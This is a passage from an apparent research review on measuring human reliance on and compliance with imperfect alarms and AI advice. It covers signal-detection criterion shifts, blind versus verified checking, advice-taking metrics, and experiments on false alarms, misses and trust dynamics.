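For the no-alert row, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.05) is −1.64, so c is half of 1.64, or 0.82. Reliance is 0.82 − 0 = 0.82, and compliance is 0 − (−0.82), also 0.82. The person's d' hardly changes, so they tell events from non-events about as well as before but are less ready to report an event when the alarm is silent.

Without the unaided row, a researcher would know only that the alert and no-alert criteria are 1.64 apart. A cautious reporter whose unaided c was already 0.82 could produce the same gap, but would have a reliance of 0 and a compliance of 1.64, because only the alerts would have changed their criterion. Wiczorek and colleagues took the idea of an unaided baseline from a study of how physicians respond to clinical reminders. With this baseline, a reliance of zero means that a person is as ready to report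 an event when there is no alert as when they have no aid. Comparing two alarms only with each other can show that people rely on one more than the other, but not whether they rely on either.

The baseline has to be recent, since people's skill and caution change as they work. Wiczorek and colleagues therefore put 40 unaided trials before each of their two blocks of 100 aided trials. In every block, participants gained ten points for each correct answer and lost ten for each wrong one, so different stakes could not explain a change in c.

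The main weakness of the criterion shift is that it requires the alarm to miss events. In a block of 100 trials, an alarm with an NPV of 0.9 misses only four or five targets, so a single answer can change a participant's hit rate by 20 percentage points or more. A participant who catches none of those targets has a hit rate of zero, for which z has no finite value, so researchers must adjust the rate before computing c.

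If the alarm never misses, there are no events in the silent trials and the no-alert hit rate does not exist. A partial remedy is to assume that the person's sensitivity is the same as in unaided work. The definitions of d' and c then give

c(no alert) = −z(false alarm rate without an alert) − d'(unaided)/2.

In the example above, this gives 1.64 − 0.84 = 0.80, close to the directly measured 0.82. The assumption fails if people stop looking carefully once they know the alarm is perfect, which they are likely to do.

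### How large the shift should be

A reliance score of 0.82 shows that the alarm's silence influenced someone's decisions, but not whether it did so by the right amount. Wiczorek and colleagues do not calculate an ideal shift, so this report adds a calculation below, using only standard signal detection theory. It assumes that half of all cases contain an event, that both kinds of error are equally bad, and that the person's evidence is independent of the alarm's both among cases with an event and among cases without one.

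Let x be the strength of the person's own evidence, measured from the midpoint between the two bell curves in standard deviations. The curve for events is centred on d'/2 and the curve for non-events on −d'/2. With two normal curves of equal width, evidence x changes the logarithm of the odds of an event by d' × x. Before the person looks, silence has already set those odds at (1 − NPV) to NPV. Adding the two gives

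log odds of an event = d' × x + ln[(1 − NPV)/NPV].

The person should report an event when the total is above zero, which happens when x exceeds ln[NPV/(1 − NPV)]/d'. In unaided work, the odds before looking are even and the best criterion is zero. The ideal shift is therefore

ideal reliance = ln[NPV/(1 − NPV)] / d'.

The same steps give an ideal compliance of ln[PPV/(1 − PPV)]/d'. PPV does not appear in the formula for reliance, nor NPV in the formula for compliance, so the derivation expresses Meyer's argument mathematically.

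A person with a d' of 1.79 who works alone is right in about 81% of cases. Their ideal reliance is ln(9)/1.79, or about 1.23, if the NPV is 0.9, and ln(2.33)/1.79, or about 0.47, if it is 0.7. The person in the table has a slightly lower d' of 1.68, and a less sensitive person should rely more on the alarm, so their ideal scores are 1.31 and 0.50. Their actual score of 0.82 would be too little reliance on an alarm with an NPV of 0.9 and too much on one with an NPV of 0.7. A reliance score can therefore indicate misuse or disuse only when researchers also consider the alarm's predictive value and the person's own ability.

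A person who relies ideally on the alarm would also sometimes intervene when there is no alert. With an NPV of 0.9 and a d' of 1.79, they would report 37% of the events that the alarm missed and wrongly report an event in about 2% of the other silent cases. They would be right in 92% of silent cases, compared with 90% if they never intervened. With an NPV of 0.7 and the same d', intervening would help much more, raising the share of correct decisions from 70% to 84%.

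Unequal costs move the unaided and no-alert criteria by the same amount, so they leave the ideal shift unchanged, but the base rate does change it. When events are rare, people already have reason to hold back without an alarm, so ln[(1 − p)/p], where p is the base rate, must be subtracted from the numerator. For the alarm described earlier, with events in a tenth of all periods and an NPV of about 0.99, the ideal shift is 1.23 for someone with a d' of 1.79. Using NPV alone would give 2.45, twice the correct figure. If the alarm tends to miss the same events that the person would miss, the person's own observation adds less information, and the person should rely on the alarm's silence more than the formula indicates.

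### Blind and verified reliance

Unlike in the ideal shift, checking takes time in most jobs, and some operators decide without checking at all. Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, therefore separate blind from verified responses. In their example, when a smoke detector rings, leaving the building at once is blind compliance, and searching for a fire before deciding is verified compliance. When the detector is silent, going straight to bed is blind reliance, and checking the kitchen first is verified reliance.

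Schuler and Yang define

blind reliance = P(no report and no check, given no alert).

Verified reliance is the share of no-alert cases in which people check, find nothing and leave things alone. The raw share defined earlier also includes cases in which people leave things alone without checking. If reliance means accepting the absence of an alert instead of using one's own judgment, verified reliance barely qualifies, because people are acting on what they found when they checked.

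Schuler and Yang had 41 students complete 100 ten-second trials each. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a cross-hair while an automated aid reported whether any of four photographs showed a threat. The photographs were on a separate display, which took half a second to switch to, so that the researchers could record each time a student checked them. The aid reported no threat in 70 trials and was right in 59 of them, a negative predictive value (NPV) of 0.84.

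Blind reliance rose from 44% of no-alert trials in the first quarter of the experiment to 65% in the last. The students' scores for detecting threats stayed about the same, while their tracking scores rose from 156 to 202. This suggests they learned to use the aid to free their attention for tracking, though practice with the joystick may also have raised their tracking scores. Blind reliance was also defensible. A correct "no threat" decision earned five points and a missed threat earned none, so checking every no-alert trial could have gained at most 0.8 points per trial, minus any tracking points lost while looking away.

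The average of 65% describes few of the students. By the last quarter, 20 of the 41 relied blindly in more than 90% of no-alert trials, and six did so in fewer than 10%. An average between these two groups can make it look as though everyone partly relies on the aid, or as though people match their rate of reliance to its NPV, when most have settled on almost always or almost never checking.

In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) combined results from 22 studies in which people used an imperfect aid while doing a second task. When there was no alert, blind reliance averaged 60% and checking averaged 35%. Agreement, which counts non-intervention with or without a check, averaged 84%. The averages come from different sets of studies, some very small (only one study for agreement), so they are not shares of a single group. But they show how much reported reliance can depend on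 whether researchers count cases in which people checked and then did not intervene.

Schuler also explains how agreement with an aid can become meaningless as a measure of reliance. If participants can check a second screen that always shows the truth, and checking it leaves no record, they will agree with the aid exactly as often as it is right. In Schuler's illustrative figures, an aid stays silent in 44 cases and is correct in 36 of them. A participant who reads only the second screen would not intervene in those 36 cases, so their reliance would appear to be 82% even if they never noticed the aid.

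### What inaction can mean

Recording whether people check still does not explain why someone failed to check. The person may trust the alarm, be inattentive, be too busy, or have concluded independently that nothing is wrong. The reason matters less to Drnec and colleagues, who want to predict and manage the behaviour. But a test of Lee and See's theory has to establish the reason, because the theory is about what causes the behaviour.

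Independent agreement is the easiest of these explanations to control for. An unaided baseline shows how often people would not have intervened without the automation, and the criterion shift removes that tendency from the score.

Inattention is harder to distinguish from reliance, because it can also raise c. Suppose someone pays less attention in no-alert trials, so that their hit rate falls from 0.80 to 0.50 while their false alarm rate stays at 0.20. Their c rises from 0 to 0.42, which the formula counts as reliance. But their d' also falls, from 1.68 to 0.84, whereas it barely changed in the earlier example. Researchers should therefore report sensitivity alongside the criterion. A fall in d' does not rule out trust, however, since people may stop paying attention because they trust the alarm.

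Researchers can study overload by varying how demanding a second task is while keeping the aid the same. If people check less when the second task is more demanding but their trust ratings stay the same, the drop in checking is probably due to workload.

The number of unprompted checks people make depends heavily on how much time and effort a check takes, although counting checks may seem more direct than counting inaction. In *A Process Model of Trust in Automation* (2014), Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton had 60 students operate a simulated drill while a tone signaled when a cart in a hidden window was ready. The students could switch to the window at any time. Four versions of the tone system had the same sensitivity but different hit rates, from 67% to 91%. People who relied appropriately on silence should have checked more often when the system missed more carts, but the number of unprompted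 checks did not differ significantly between versions.

That result is weak evidence that the students were indifferent to misses. Drilling earned three minerals a second and a ready cart earned 100, so a two-second look meant losing only about six minerals. The students therefore had little reason to check less often, even with the best system. Zuniga and colleagues also point out that they never told participants when the system had missed a cart.

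Inconsistent labels also make studies harder to compare. In an example about software that helps radiologists find tumours, Zuniga and colleagues use "reliance" for agreeing with the software that there is a tumour and "compliance" for agreeing that there is none, which reverses Meyer's usage. They then summarise an earlier experiment as showing that misses affected only compliance, which Meyer would call reliance. Anyone who combines results by label without checking the definitions will misclassify such findings.

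Kohn and colleagues distinguish reliance from compliance differently than Meyer does. In their classification of behaviours that express trust, reliance is passive, because the operator does not interfere with the automation. Compliance is active and includes accepting a recommendation as well as responding to an alert. Passing a product because a green bar reads "Pass" could therefore count as compliance for Kohn and colleagues, although it is reliance for Meyer. They class delegating a task or staking money on the automation as active risk-taking, and intervening or taking over as active distrust.

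### Other behavioural measures

The share of time that people leave automation engaged measures their decision to hand over control but not what they do afterwards. *How Can I Trust You?* (2025), a driving study, describes reliance on an automated car as both keeping the automation active and monitoring it less. A driver who keeps it active but watches the road closely relies on it much less in terms of monitoring, so studies that measure time engaged also need to measure monitoring.

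People can also delegate only part of a task. In *Quantifying Calibration*, Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025) designed a game in which players sort pieces on a conveyor belt and can hand any share of the work to a robot called Otto. Otto never sorts a piece wrongly, but it sorts only 20%, 50% or 80% of its pieces in time, depending on the round. After every 20 pieces, the game pauses and players rate how much they trust Otto and how much they trust their own capability. Researchers could compare the difference between the two ratings with the share of work that players delegate. Delegation also reflects workload, because at the belt's speed each player can sort only 80% of the pieces alone.

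An override occurs when a person takes over from the automation or reverses its decision. Overrides are easy to log, but their number depends on how often the automation goes wrong. Ten overrides may indicate excellent judgment if the system made ten mistakes, but they indicate disuse if it made none. The absence of overrides is also ambiguous, as was the Buncefield supervisor's inaction.

Studies of AI advice also measure agreement, which is the share of final answers that match the AI system's answer. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes two more measures that researchers can use if they also record an initial answer. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. For numerical estimates, the weight of advice measures how far the person moves from their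 first estimate towards the advice.

The switch fraction does not measure whether people were right to switch. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure this. Ten of them used a pair of scores that Max Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the advice, out of those where their first answer was wrong and the advice was correct. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person keeps their first answer, out of those where it was correct and the advice was wrong.

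Suppose someone answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 70 right at first, and then sees answers from an AI system that gets 80 right. Both are right on 56 questions and both are wrong on six. They disagree on the other 38, where the AI is right on 24 and the person on 14. The person adopts the AI's answer on 18 of the 24 and on seven of the 14. These figures give

- an agreement of 87%, of which 62 percentage points were there before the person saw any advice
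- a switch fraction of 25/38, or 66%
- a relative AI reliance of 18/24, or 75%
- a relative self-reliance of 7/14, or 50%
- a final accuracy of 81%, one point above the AI alone.

The high agreement suggests that the person follows the AI in almost every case, but the last three figures show that they switch somewhat selectively and gain very little from doing so.

Raees and Papangelis found no agreement on which measures to use. Another ten of the 22 experiments measured reliance by the final answer alone, so any wrong answer that matched the AI's counted as over-reliance. The remaining two also measured whether the AI's influence was beneficial or detrimental. Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance in two ways. The definition in their comparison of approaches includes cases in which the person was wrong before seeing the wrong advice. In their list of formulas, over-reliance is the number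 of correct first answers that people changed to wrong ones, divided by all initial disagreements. In the example, the person ends up with 13 of the AI's 20 wrong answers, so over-reliance is 65% by the first definition. By the second, it is 7/38, or 18%.

The main measures compare as follows:

| Measure | What researchers count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw no-alert reliance | Share of no-alert cases without intervention | Can be high in people who ignore the aid |
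| Response time | Time saved on correct "no event" answers | Needs an answer in every case |
| Criterion shift | c without an alert minus c unaided | Needs unaided trials and enough missed events |
| Blind reliance | Share of no-alert cases with neither a check nor an intervention | Needs a record of every check |
| Time engaged or share delegated | Time or work given to the automation | Does not show how closely people monitor it |
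| Overrides | Times people take over or reverse a decision | Depends on how often the automation errs |
| Switch fraction | Share of initial disagreements in which people adopt the advice | Does not show whether the advice was right |
| Relative AI reliance and self-reliance | Correct switches to the advice and correct refusals to switch | Need an initial answer and a known correct one |

Asking participants for an initial answer makes the advice measures more informative but changes the task. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants had to form their own view before seeing the AI's. Someone relying on a silent alarm usually forms no view, and people often use alarms to avoid that effort. People who switch answers sensibly after working through a question may still accept answers uncritically when they don't have to think first. Twenty of the 22 experiments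 used crowd workers or other lay participants, who had little at stake in the answers.

Conversations with a language model are even harder to score because they may contain no single decision to accept or reject. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a user can adopt one part of an answer and reject another, or adopt the model's framing without copying its words. They suggest measuring how much a user's draft changes over the exchange and whether the user opens the sources that the model cites. Counting opened sources is closer to Schuler and Yang's approach than to the switch fraction, because it measures whether people check and does not require a known correct answer.

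## Experiments on false alarms and missed events

According to Meyer's analysis, misses should reduce reliance on a silent alarm, but false alarms should not. Researchers have tested this by comparing groups whose alarms make different kinds of error. Participants usually also have a second task, which they do worse on when they stop to check what the alarm monitors.

### One kind of trust or two

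In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, Dixon and Wickens (2006) had 32 people in one experiment and 24 in another fly a simulated drone while searching for targets and monitoring the aircraft's systems. When alarms were unreliable, false alarms were associated with poorer detection of system failures, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks. They concluded that compliance and reliance are "relatively independent of each other". But participants typically experienced only two or three errors of the more common kind, so a modest effect of false alarms on reliance could have gone undetected.

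Eye movements give a more direct view of what people do while an alarm is silent. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, recorded where 39 student pilots looked during similar flights. The pilots either had no alarm or had one of three versions:

| Alarm | Share of gaze on the system gauges in quiet periods | Delay before looking at the gauges after an alert |
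|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 19 s (after the failure itself) |
| No errors | 5.7% | 4.5 s |
| Mostly false alarms | 11.3% | 16 s |
| Mostly misses | 18.6% | 4.0 s |

Pilots whose alarm mostly missed failures watched the gauges more than pilots with no alarm, but when an alert sounded they looked almost immediately. Pilots whose alarm mostly gave false alarms watched the gauges less in quiet periods and, after an alert, took four times as long to look.

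The pilots with many false alarms were slower to respond to alerts than the other group, and less watchful when the alarm was silent. A single level of trust cannot explain both results, because pilots who trusted their alarm less would have been slower to respond but more watchful during silence. At least two things must therefore differ between the groups.

Rice and Hunt (2009) reached the same conclusion in *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation*, where participants searched images for enemy targets. They varied an aid's reliability and its type of error, and found that of four theories, only the one with multiple processes explained people's responses. In a related experiment, Rice had participants search aerial photographs for weapons with aids that were 55% to 100% accurate. False alarms greatly reduced compliance and slightly reduced reliance, while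 misses greatly reduced reliance and slightly reduced compliance.

The spillover also appears in the eye-tracking results. Pilots whose alarm often sounded falsely spent about twice as much of their time watching the gauges as pilots with an error-free alarm. Wickens and colleagues suggest that the false alarms had made these pilots generally suspicious. However, their alarm also missed one failure in ten, so some extra watching was justified.

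### False alarms without misses

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, removed that ambiguity with an alarm that gave many false alarms but never missed a failure. In 30-second trials, 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while monitoring a gauge for readings outside a safe range. The range changed from trial to trial, so reading the gauge took some mental arithmetic. One group's alarm signalled all 40 failures in 80 trials but also gave 32 false alarms, for a PPV of 0.56 and an NPV of 1. Another group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures, for a PPV of 1 and an NPV of 0.56. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

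Students with the false-alarm-prone alarm therefore had no reason to look at the gauge until the alarm sounded. To see whether they looked anyway, Dixon and colleagues measured tracking error early in each trial, before any failure or alert. It averaged 243 for this group and 182 for the group whose alarm missed failures, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the groups with an error-free alarm or no alarm, it was roughly 100 to 130. False alarms also slowed responses to genuine alerts, which took 1.69 seconds, compared with 0.41 seconds with the error-free alarm. Misses caused no such delay. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms reduce both compliance and reliance, whereas misses reduce only reliance.

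When reliance is measured by agreement with the silent alarm, however, false alarms hardly affected it. When the alarm was correctly silent, students with many false alarms agreed with it 92% of the time, and students with the error-free alarm agreed 93% of the time. But agreement includes cases in which students checked first, so it does not measure extra checking, which tracking error can measure at least indirectly.

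The extra checking may not have reflected distrust, though. Every trial began in silence, and in this group an alert followed in 72 of the 80 trials, between 5 and 12 seconds after the start. A student who expects to judge an alert within seconds has good reason to read a difficult gauge in advance. Dixon and colleagues considered this explanation but doubted it, because these students took longer to respond to alerts, when reading ahead should have made them faster. They also found the extra checking in trials where the alarm stayed silent and nothing failed. But this group had only eight such trials, and the students could not have known at the start of a trial that no alert was coming.

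### The same silence with more false alarms

Wiczorek and colleagues' image search experiment doesn't have this problem, because a red or green cue appeared before every image. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of nine digits, 15 with each of four aids. Two of the aids had different positive predictive values (PPVs), 0.75 and 0.95, but the same negative predictive value (NPV), 0.9, so their green "no target" cues were equally informative.

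The students nevertheless relied more on the green cue from the aid with fewer false alarms (p = 0.007). When the PPV was 0.75, reliance, measured by the shift in criterion, was not significantly above zero. After some practice, unaided students in the less accurate conditions had a d' of about 1.4. With that d', the ideal shift at an NPV of 0.9 is ln(9)/1.4, or about 1.6. These students therefore relied far too little on a cue that was right 90% of the time.

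Other measures make the finding less clear. After a green cue, correct "no target" answers came 0.94 seconds faster than in unaided trials when the PPV was 0.95, and 0.42 seconds faster when it was 0.75. The smaller gain is more than twice its standard error of 0.16 seconds, so the green cue, or practice, had some effect even with the worse aid. Neither group showed reliance in its confidence ratings. False alarms clearly weakened reliance in this experiment, but they may not have eliminated it.

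The aid with more false alarms was also less accurate overall. It was right in about 81% of trials, compared with about 92% for the other aid, so the students may have been reacting to its lower accuracy rather than to false alarms in particular. In a reverse comparison, PPV stayed at 0.9 and NPV was either 0.75 or 0.95. Overall accuracy differed by the same amount, but compliance did not change significantly. With 15 students per group, this result cannot exclude a small effect of misses on compliance, but it suggests that false alarms affect behavior more widely than misses do.

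### Why false alarms might matter more

The usual explanation is that false alarms are easier to notice than misses. When an alert interrupts people and they find nothing wrong, they know at once that it was false. They may discover a miss much later or never. If people judge the whole system by the errors they notice, frequent false alarms will also make them less confident that all is well when the system is silent. Dixon and colleagues add that designers should not assume people will notice information just because it has serious consequences.

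However, Wiczorek and colleagues made both kinds of error equally visible by showing students a cue on every trial and telling them after every answer whether it was correct. False alarms still had the wider effect. A version of the explanation could still hold if people pay more attention to red cues than to green ones, even when both appear for the same time.

People may also be more afraid of missing an event than of reacting unnecessarily, so that any loss of trust makes them check more when the alarm is silent. A 2010 experiment by Gérard and Manzey appears to support this idea, but people without any special fear of misses should show the same pattern. Lowering PPV from 0.9 to 0.7 reduced compliance by about 25%, and lowering NPV only from 0.98 to 0.93 reduced reliance by about as much. The drop in reliance looks excessive for a few misses, but the ideal criterion shift depends on the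 logarithm of the odds that the alarm is right. That logarithm falls by 1.35 for the change in PPV and by 1.31 for the change in NPV, so the two reactions should be about equal.

False alarms do not always damage trust more than misses do. In the experiment with a simulated farm vehicle described next, people gave an alarm higher trust ratings when its errors were mostly false alarms than when they were mostly misses.

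### The farm-vehicle study

In *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, Sanchez (2006) had 60 younger and 60 older adults drive a simulated farm vehicle for an hour. They used arrow keys to keep a moving square away from the edges of a box, while an alarm warned of deer ahead. Holding down the spacebar showed the view outside but disabled the arrow keys. Half the participants experienced ten false alarms and then one miss, and the other half experienced ten misses and then one false alarm. Participants lost one acre of land each time they swerved at a false alarm or hit a deer.

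Sanchez recorded whether people looked outside in each 15-second period. People whose alarm mostly gave false alarms looked out less when it was silent and more when it sounded than people whose alarm mostly missed deer. Older adults checked alerts more often than younger adults, but the two age groups did not differ significantly during silence. In a separate group of 20 young men with farming experience, those whose alarm mostly gave false alarms also checked less during silence.

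At first sight, this contradicts the experiments in which false alarms reduced reliance. But Sanchez compared false alarms with misses and had no group with an error-free alarm or no alarm. More reliance in the false-alarm group could mean that false alarms raised reliance, or only that misses lowered it more. Setting out each experiment's comparison removes most of the conflict:

| Experiment | Alarm with many false alarms, compared with | Measure | Reliance with many false alarms |
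|---|---|---|---|
| Wickens and colleagues | Error-free alarm | Gaze on the gauges | Lower |
| Wickens and colleagues | Alarm with many misses | Gaze on the gauges | Higher |
| Dixon and colleagues | Error-free alarm | Tracking error | Lower |
| Dixon and colleagues | Error-free alarm | Agreement with correct silence | About the same |
| Dixon and colleagues | Alarm with many misses | Tracking error | No significant difference |
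| Dixon and colleagues | Alarm with many misses | Agreement with correct silence | Higher |
| Wiczorek and colleagues | Alarm with fewer false alarms and the same NPV | Criterion shift | Lower |
| Sanchez | Alarm with many misses | Looks outside | Higher |

People rely on an alarm's silence less when the alarm gives many false alarms than when it gives few or none, but usually more than when it misses many events. Both findings are consistent with misses greatly reducing this reliance and false alarms reducing it less.

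Differences between the tasks could also matter. In the farm-vehicle study, the false-alarm-prone alarm had a PPV of 0.83, compared with 0.56 in Dixon and colleagues' experiment, so people had less reason to distrust it. It was silent for three-quarters of the hour, which gave people time to learn that silence was safe. Misses were also easy to notice, because anyone who overlooked the deer saw the word "collision" on the screen. If false alarms usually do more damage because they are more noticeable than misses, this feedback should reduce the difference in how noticeable they are. Finally, each look outside interrupted the other task, whereas Wiczorek and colleagues' students had nothing else to do, so they gained little from accepting a green cue without thought.

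The farm-vehicle study had only ten people in each combination of age, error type and timing of errors. For some participants, all the errors came in the second half hour. During the first half hour, when the alarm made no errors, the younger adults in this group who were assigned to false alarms checked significantly more during silence than those assigned to misses. Chance differences between groups can therefore be large enough to reach significance in Sanchez's analysis of behaviour over time.

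The people with many false alarms also probably did not rely too much on silence. Their alarm was silent in 180 periods and missed a deer in only one. A typical look lasted 0.87 seconds, so looking once in every silent period would have taken over two and a half minutes in total and saved one acre. They also lost an acre for every 15 seconds that the square spent at the edge of its box, so not looking was reasonable.

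### Telling people about false alarms

People usually have to learn an alarm's error rates from experience. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) tested whether telling people about them helps. Seventy participants searched sonar images for naval mines, with and without a system that drew a box around suspected mines. In one block of 100 trials, the system gave false alarms on 12% of the images without a mine and missed 22% of the mines. In another block, it gave false alarms on 24% and missed 10%. Its sensitivity (d') was 2 and its accuracy was 83% in both blocks. The researchers told half the participants the false alarm rate before each block.

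Participants who did not know the rates were more willing to report a mine when the system gave more false alarms. Their criterion fell from 1.12 in the block with fewer false alarms to 1.01 in the block with more, while that of informed participants hardly changed (1.12 to 1.09). Informed participants also trusted the system more than uninformed participants did. Trust did not differ significantly between the two false alarm rates in either group, which suggests that swapping misses for false alarms need not reduce trust when overall accuracy stays the same.

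Knocton and colleagues interpret the steadier criterion as more appropriate use of the system, but it is hard to tell whether reliance improved. The block with more false alarms had a lower PPV (0.79 instead of 0.87) and a higher NPV (0.88 instead of 0.80), so a well-informed person should have complied with alerts less and relied on silence more. Both changes raise the criterion for reporting a mine, while the greater number of alerts lowers the overall criterion. Knocton and colleagues combined these effects by calculating one criterion from all the trials in a block. Separate criteria for alerts and silence, as Wiczorek and colleagues used, would show whether the information changed both responses in the right direction.

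The information also did not significantly improve detection. Participants were right in 84% of trials in their second unaided block, compared with 81% and 82% in the two aided blocks. Their sensitivity and confidence in their own ability were lower in the block with more false alarms than in the second unaided block. Because the system was no more accurate than the participants, they could have gained from it only by combining its evidence well with their own.

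### Warnings of road hazards

Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, tested both false alarms and missed events with dashcam footage. In their first experiment, 46 drivers watched short clips that all contained a hazard and indicated as fast as possible whether it was on the left or right. In one block, beeps warned of the hazard in 80% of the clips; another block had no warnings. The drivers responded faster with a warning, even if it came a tenth of a second late. When the warning failed to sound, they were about as fast as in the block without warnings, so they had not begun to depend on it.

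In the second experiment, 48 other drivers watched clips of which only half contained a hazard, and the warnings included false alarms. Warnings were correctly given or withheld in 80% of clips for one group and 50% for the other. They no longer helped either group detect hazards faster or more accurately. Drivers also identified safe clips no faster when a warning was correctly withheld than in a block with no warnings. That comparison is a weak test of reliance because drivers could not report that a clip was safe until it ended.

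Song and Wolfe conclude that drivers tolerate missing warnings but ignore warnings when some are false. However, besides adding false alarms, the second experiment reduced the share of clips with a hazard from all to half, and drivers now had to decide whether there was a hazard at all. Drivers whose warnings were 50% accurate were right to ignore them, because the warnings carried no information. The other group might have gained something from the warnings, but those drivers were already attentive and detected most hazards without help. A distracted driver would have more to gain from a warning, but would also be more likely to miss a hazard if the warning failed to sound.

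### When a silent alarm is wrong

An omission error is a failure to act on an event because the automation did not announce it. Evidence that automation causes such errors comes from comparisons with unaided work. In a flight simulation published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people with a highly reliable monitoring aid overlooked more of the events that the aid failed to report than people without an aid did. Similarly, in 2017, David Lyell and colleagues found that medical students made more prescribing errors when electronic prescribing software failed to warn them than when they had no such software.

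People catch far more missed events when they expect misses. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, students who knew that their alarm often missed failures accepted its silence in only 5% of the cases in which it was wrong, but this vigilance made their tracking worse. In the farm-vehicle study, only 17 of 140 people (12%, counting the farmers) caught the one unexpected error, which differed from the ten before it, whereas people caught 54% of the other errors. These figures combine misses with false alarms, so they do not measure omission errors alone, but they show how poorly people guard against a kind of error they have not been seeing.

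When an alarm misses fewer events, people are less likely to catch each miss, but the misses can still do less harm in total because there are fewer of them. If the same rates applied to misses alone, people would overlook between four and five of ten expected misses, but on average less than one if there were only a single unexpected miss.

The number of omission errors that reliance adds can be estimated as

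extra omission errors = events the alarm misses × (unaided hit rate − hit rate during silence).

The person in the earlier example detects 80% of events alone, 50% when the alarm is silent and 95% when it sounds. If the alarm sounds for 90 of 100 events, this person overlooks five of the ten it misses, three more than they would overlook unaided. But they overlook only four or five of the other 90, instead of 18. In total they miss nine or ten events with the alarm and 20 without it, so omission errors alone do not make the alarm bad.

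People with a heavy workload can do worse with a poor alarm than with none. In an experiment by Wickens and colleagues, student pilots who were busy inspecting targets detected 92% of system failures without an alarm, 58% with an alarm that mostly missed failures, and 42% with one that mostly gave false alarms. The alarm with many false alarms had announced nine failures in ten, so most of the failures its users missed came from ignoring alerts rather than from assuming that silence meant nothing was wrong.

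## Simulated-plant experiments on choosing manual or automatic control

The alarm experiments mostly varied which errors the machine made. Most of the evidence that people also compare a machine's ability with their own comes from a simulated pasteurisation plant, whose operators could run the equipment by hand or leave it to automatic controllers.

Pasteurisation heats a liquid enough to kill germs without spoiling it. Participants controlled two pumps and a heater in a simulated pasteurisation plant, and could set each to manual or automatic. Lee and See call such simulations microworlds, meaning simplified versions of a real system that keep its essential elements but omit the complications that would make a controlled experiment impossible.

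Researchers scored reliance as the share of time a controller was on automatic. Someone who left a pump on automatic for three minutes of a four-minute trial would score 75% for that pump. They measured performance as the plant's total output divided by its total input.

### How trust responds to a fault

In Lee and Moray's first experiment, published in 1992, participants ran the plant for 60 trials over three days and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports that pump faults occurred on trials 26 and 40. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024) adds that one fault lasted a single trial and the other affected every trial on another day.

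Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and fell sharply when it failed. The effects of both kinds of fault were also spread over several trials, as John Lee (1992) reported in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, the dissertation that covers this experiment and three later ones. Lee and Moray described the delay with an equation, which Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023) set out in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*:

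T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

T is trust on trial t, P is the plant's performance, F records whether there was a fault, and a is random noise. A₁ and A₂ are the weights of performance and faults, and the three φ terms determine how much the previous trial affects current trust.

As an invented example, suppose φ₁ is 0.7, a fault lowers trust by 2 points (A₂ = −2), φ₃ is zero and performance has no effect. After a one-trial fault, trust is 2 points below its usual level, then 1.4, 1.0, 0.7 and 0.5 points below on the next four trials. If the fault persists, each trial adds a new loss to what remains of the earlier ones. Trust is then 2 points below its usual level, then 3.4, then 4.4, and eventually settles 6.7 points below, more than three times the largest drop from a one-trial fault.

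Lee and Moray's equation predicts trust, not the use of automatic control. It also gives a rise in performance the same weight as an equal fall, which is probably wrong. Yang and colleagues had 75 people each make 40 memory decisions with an aid, and wrong recommendations lowered trust more than correct ones raised it. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues report that a later model, which allows for this difference, predicted trust better than the equation did.

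Yang and colleagues also found that a correct recommendation raised trust more when the participant's own first answer had been wrong. People's trust in a machine thus already reflects some comparison with themselves, which complicates measuring trust and self-confidence separately and subtracting one from the other.

The wording of the instructions may also have affected the trust ratings. Lee and Moray told participants that they would "assess the plant's performance" on four criteria: predictability, dependability, faith and trust. Dekarske and colleagues suspect that this encouraged people to base their trust ratings on performance, whatever the cause. Someone who blamed a poor trial on their own clumsiness with the heater might still have given the plant a low score.

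Lee and Moray analysed how participants changed their strategies when faults occurred, and suggested that the choice between manual and automatic control depends on trust together with self-confidence. They had not yet tested this idea.

### What trust is based on

In *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray (1996) describe two experiments with a similar plant on what people's trust consists of and whether they use the automation they trust. Trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even if it didn't affect the plant's overall performance. An operator who compares trust with self-confidence could therefore reject a controller over a harmless flaw.

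Participants who lost trust in one function of an automatic component also trusted its other function less, but their trust in an independent component did not change. If people at Buncefield had reacted in the same way to the sticking gauge, they would have doubted the alarms that depended on its reading but still trusted the separate high-level switch, which was inoperable for a reason unrelated to the gauge.

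Muir and Moray found a high positive correlation between trust in the automation and its use, with participants preferring manual control when they distrusted it. Participants also monitored the automation more when they trusted it less, as did those in John Lee's fourth experiment. Time spent in automatic control therefore measures only part of reliance in these experiments too.

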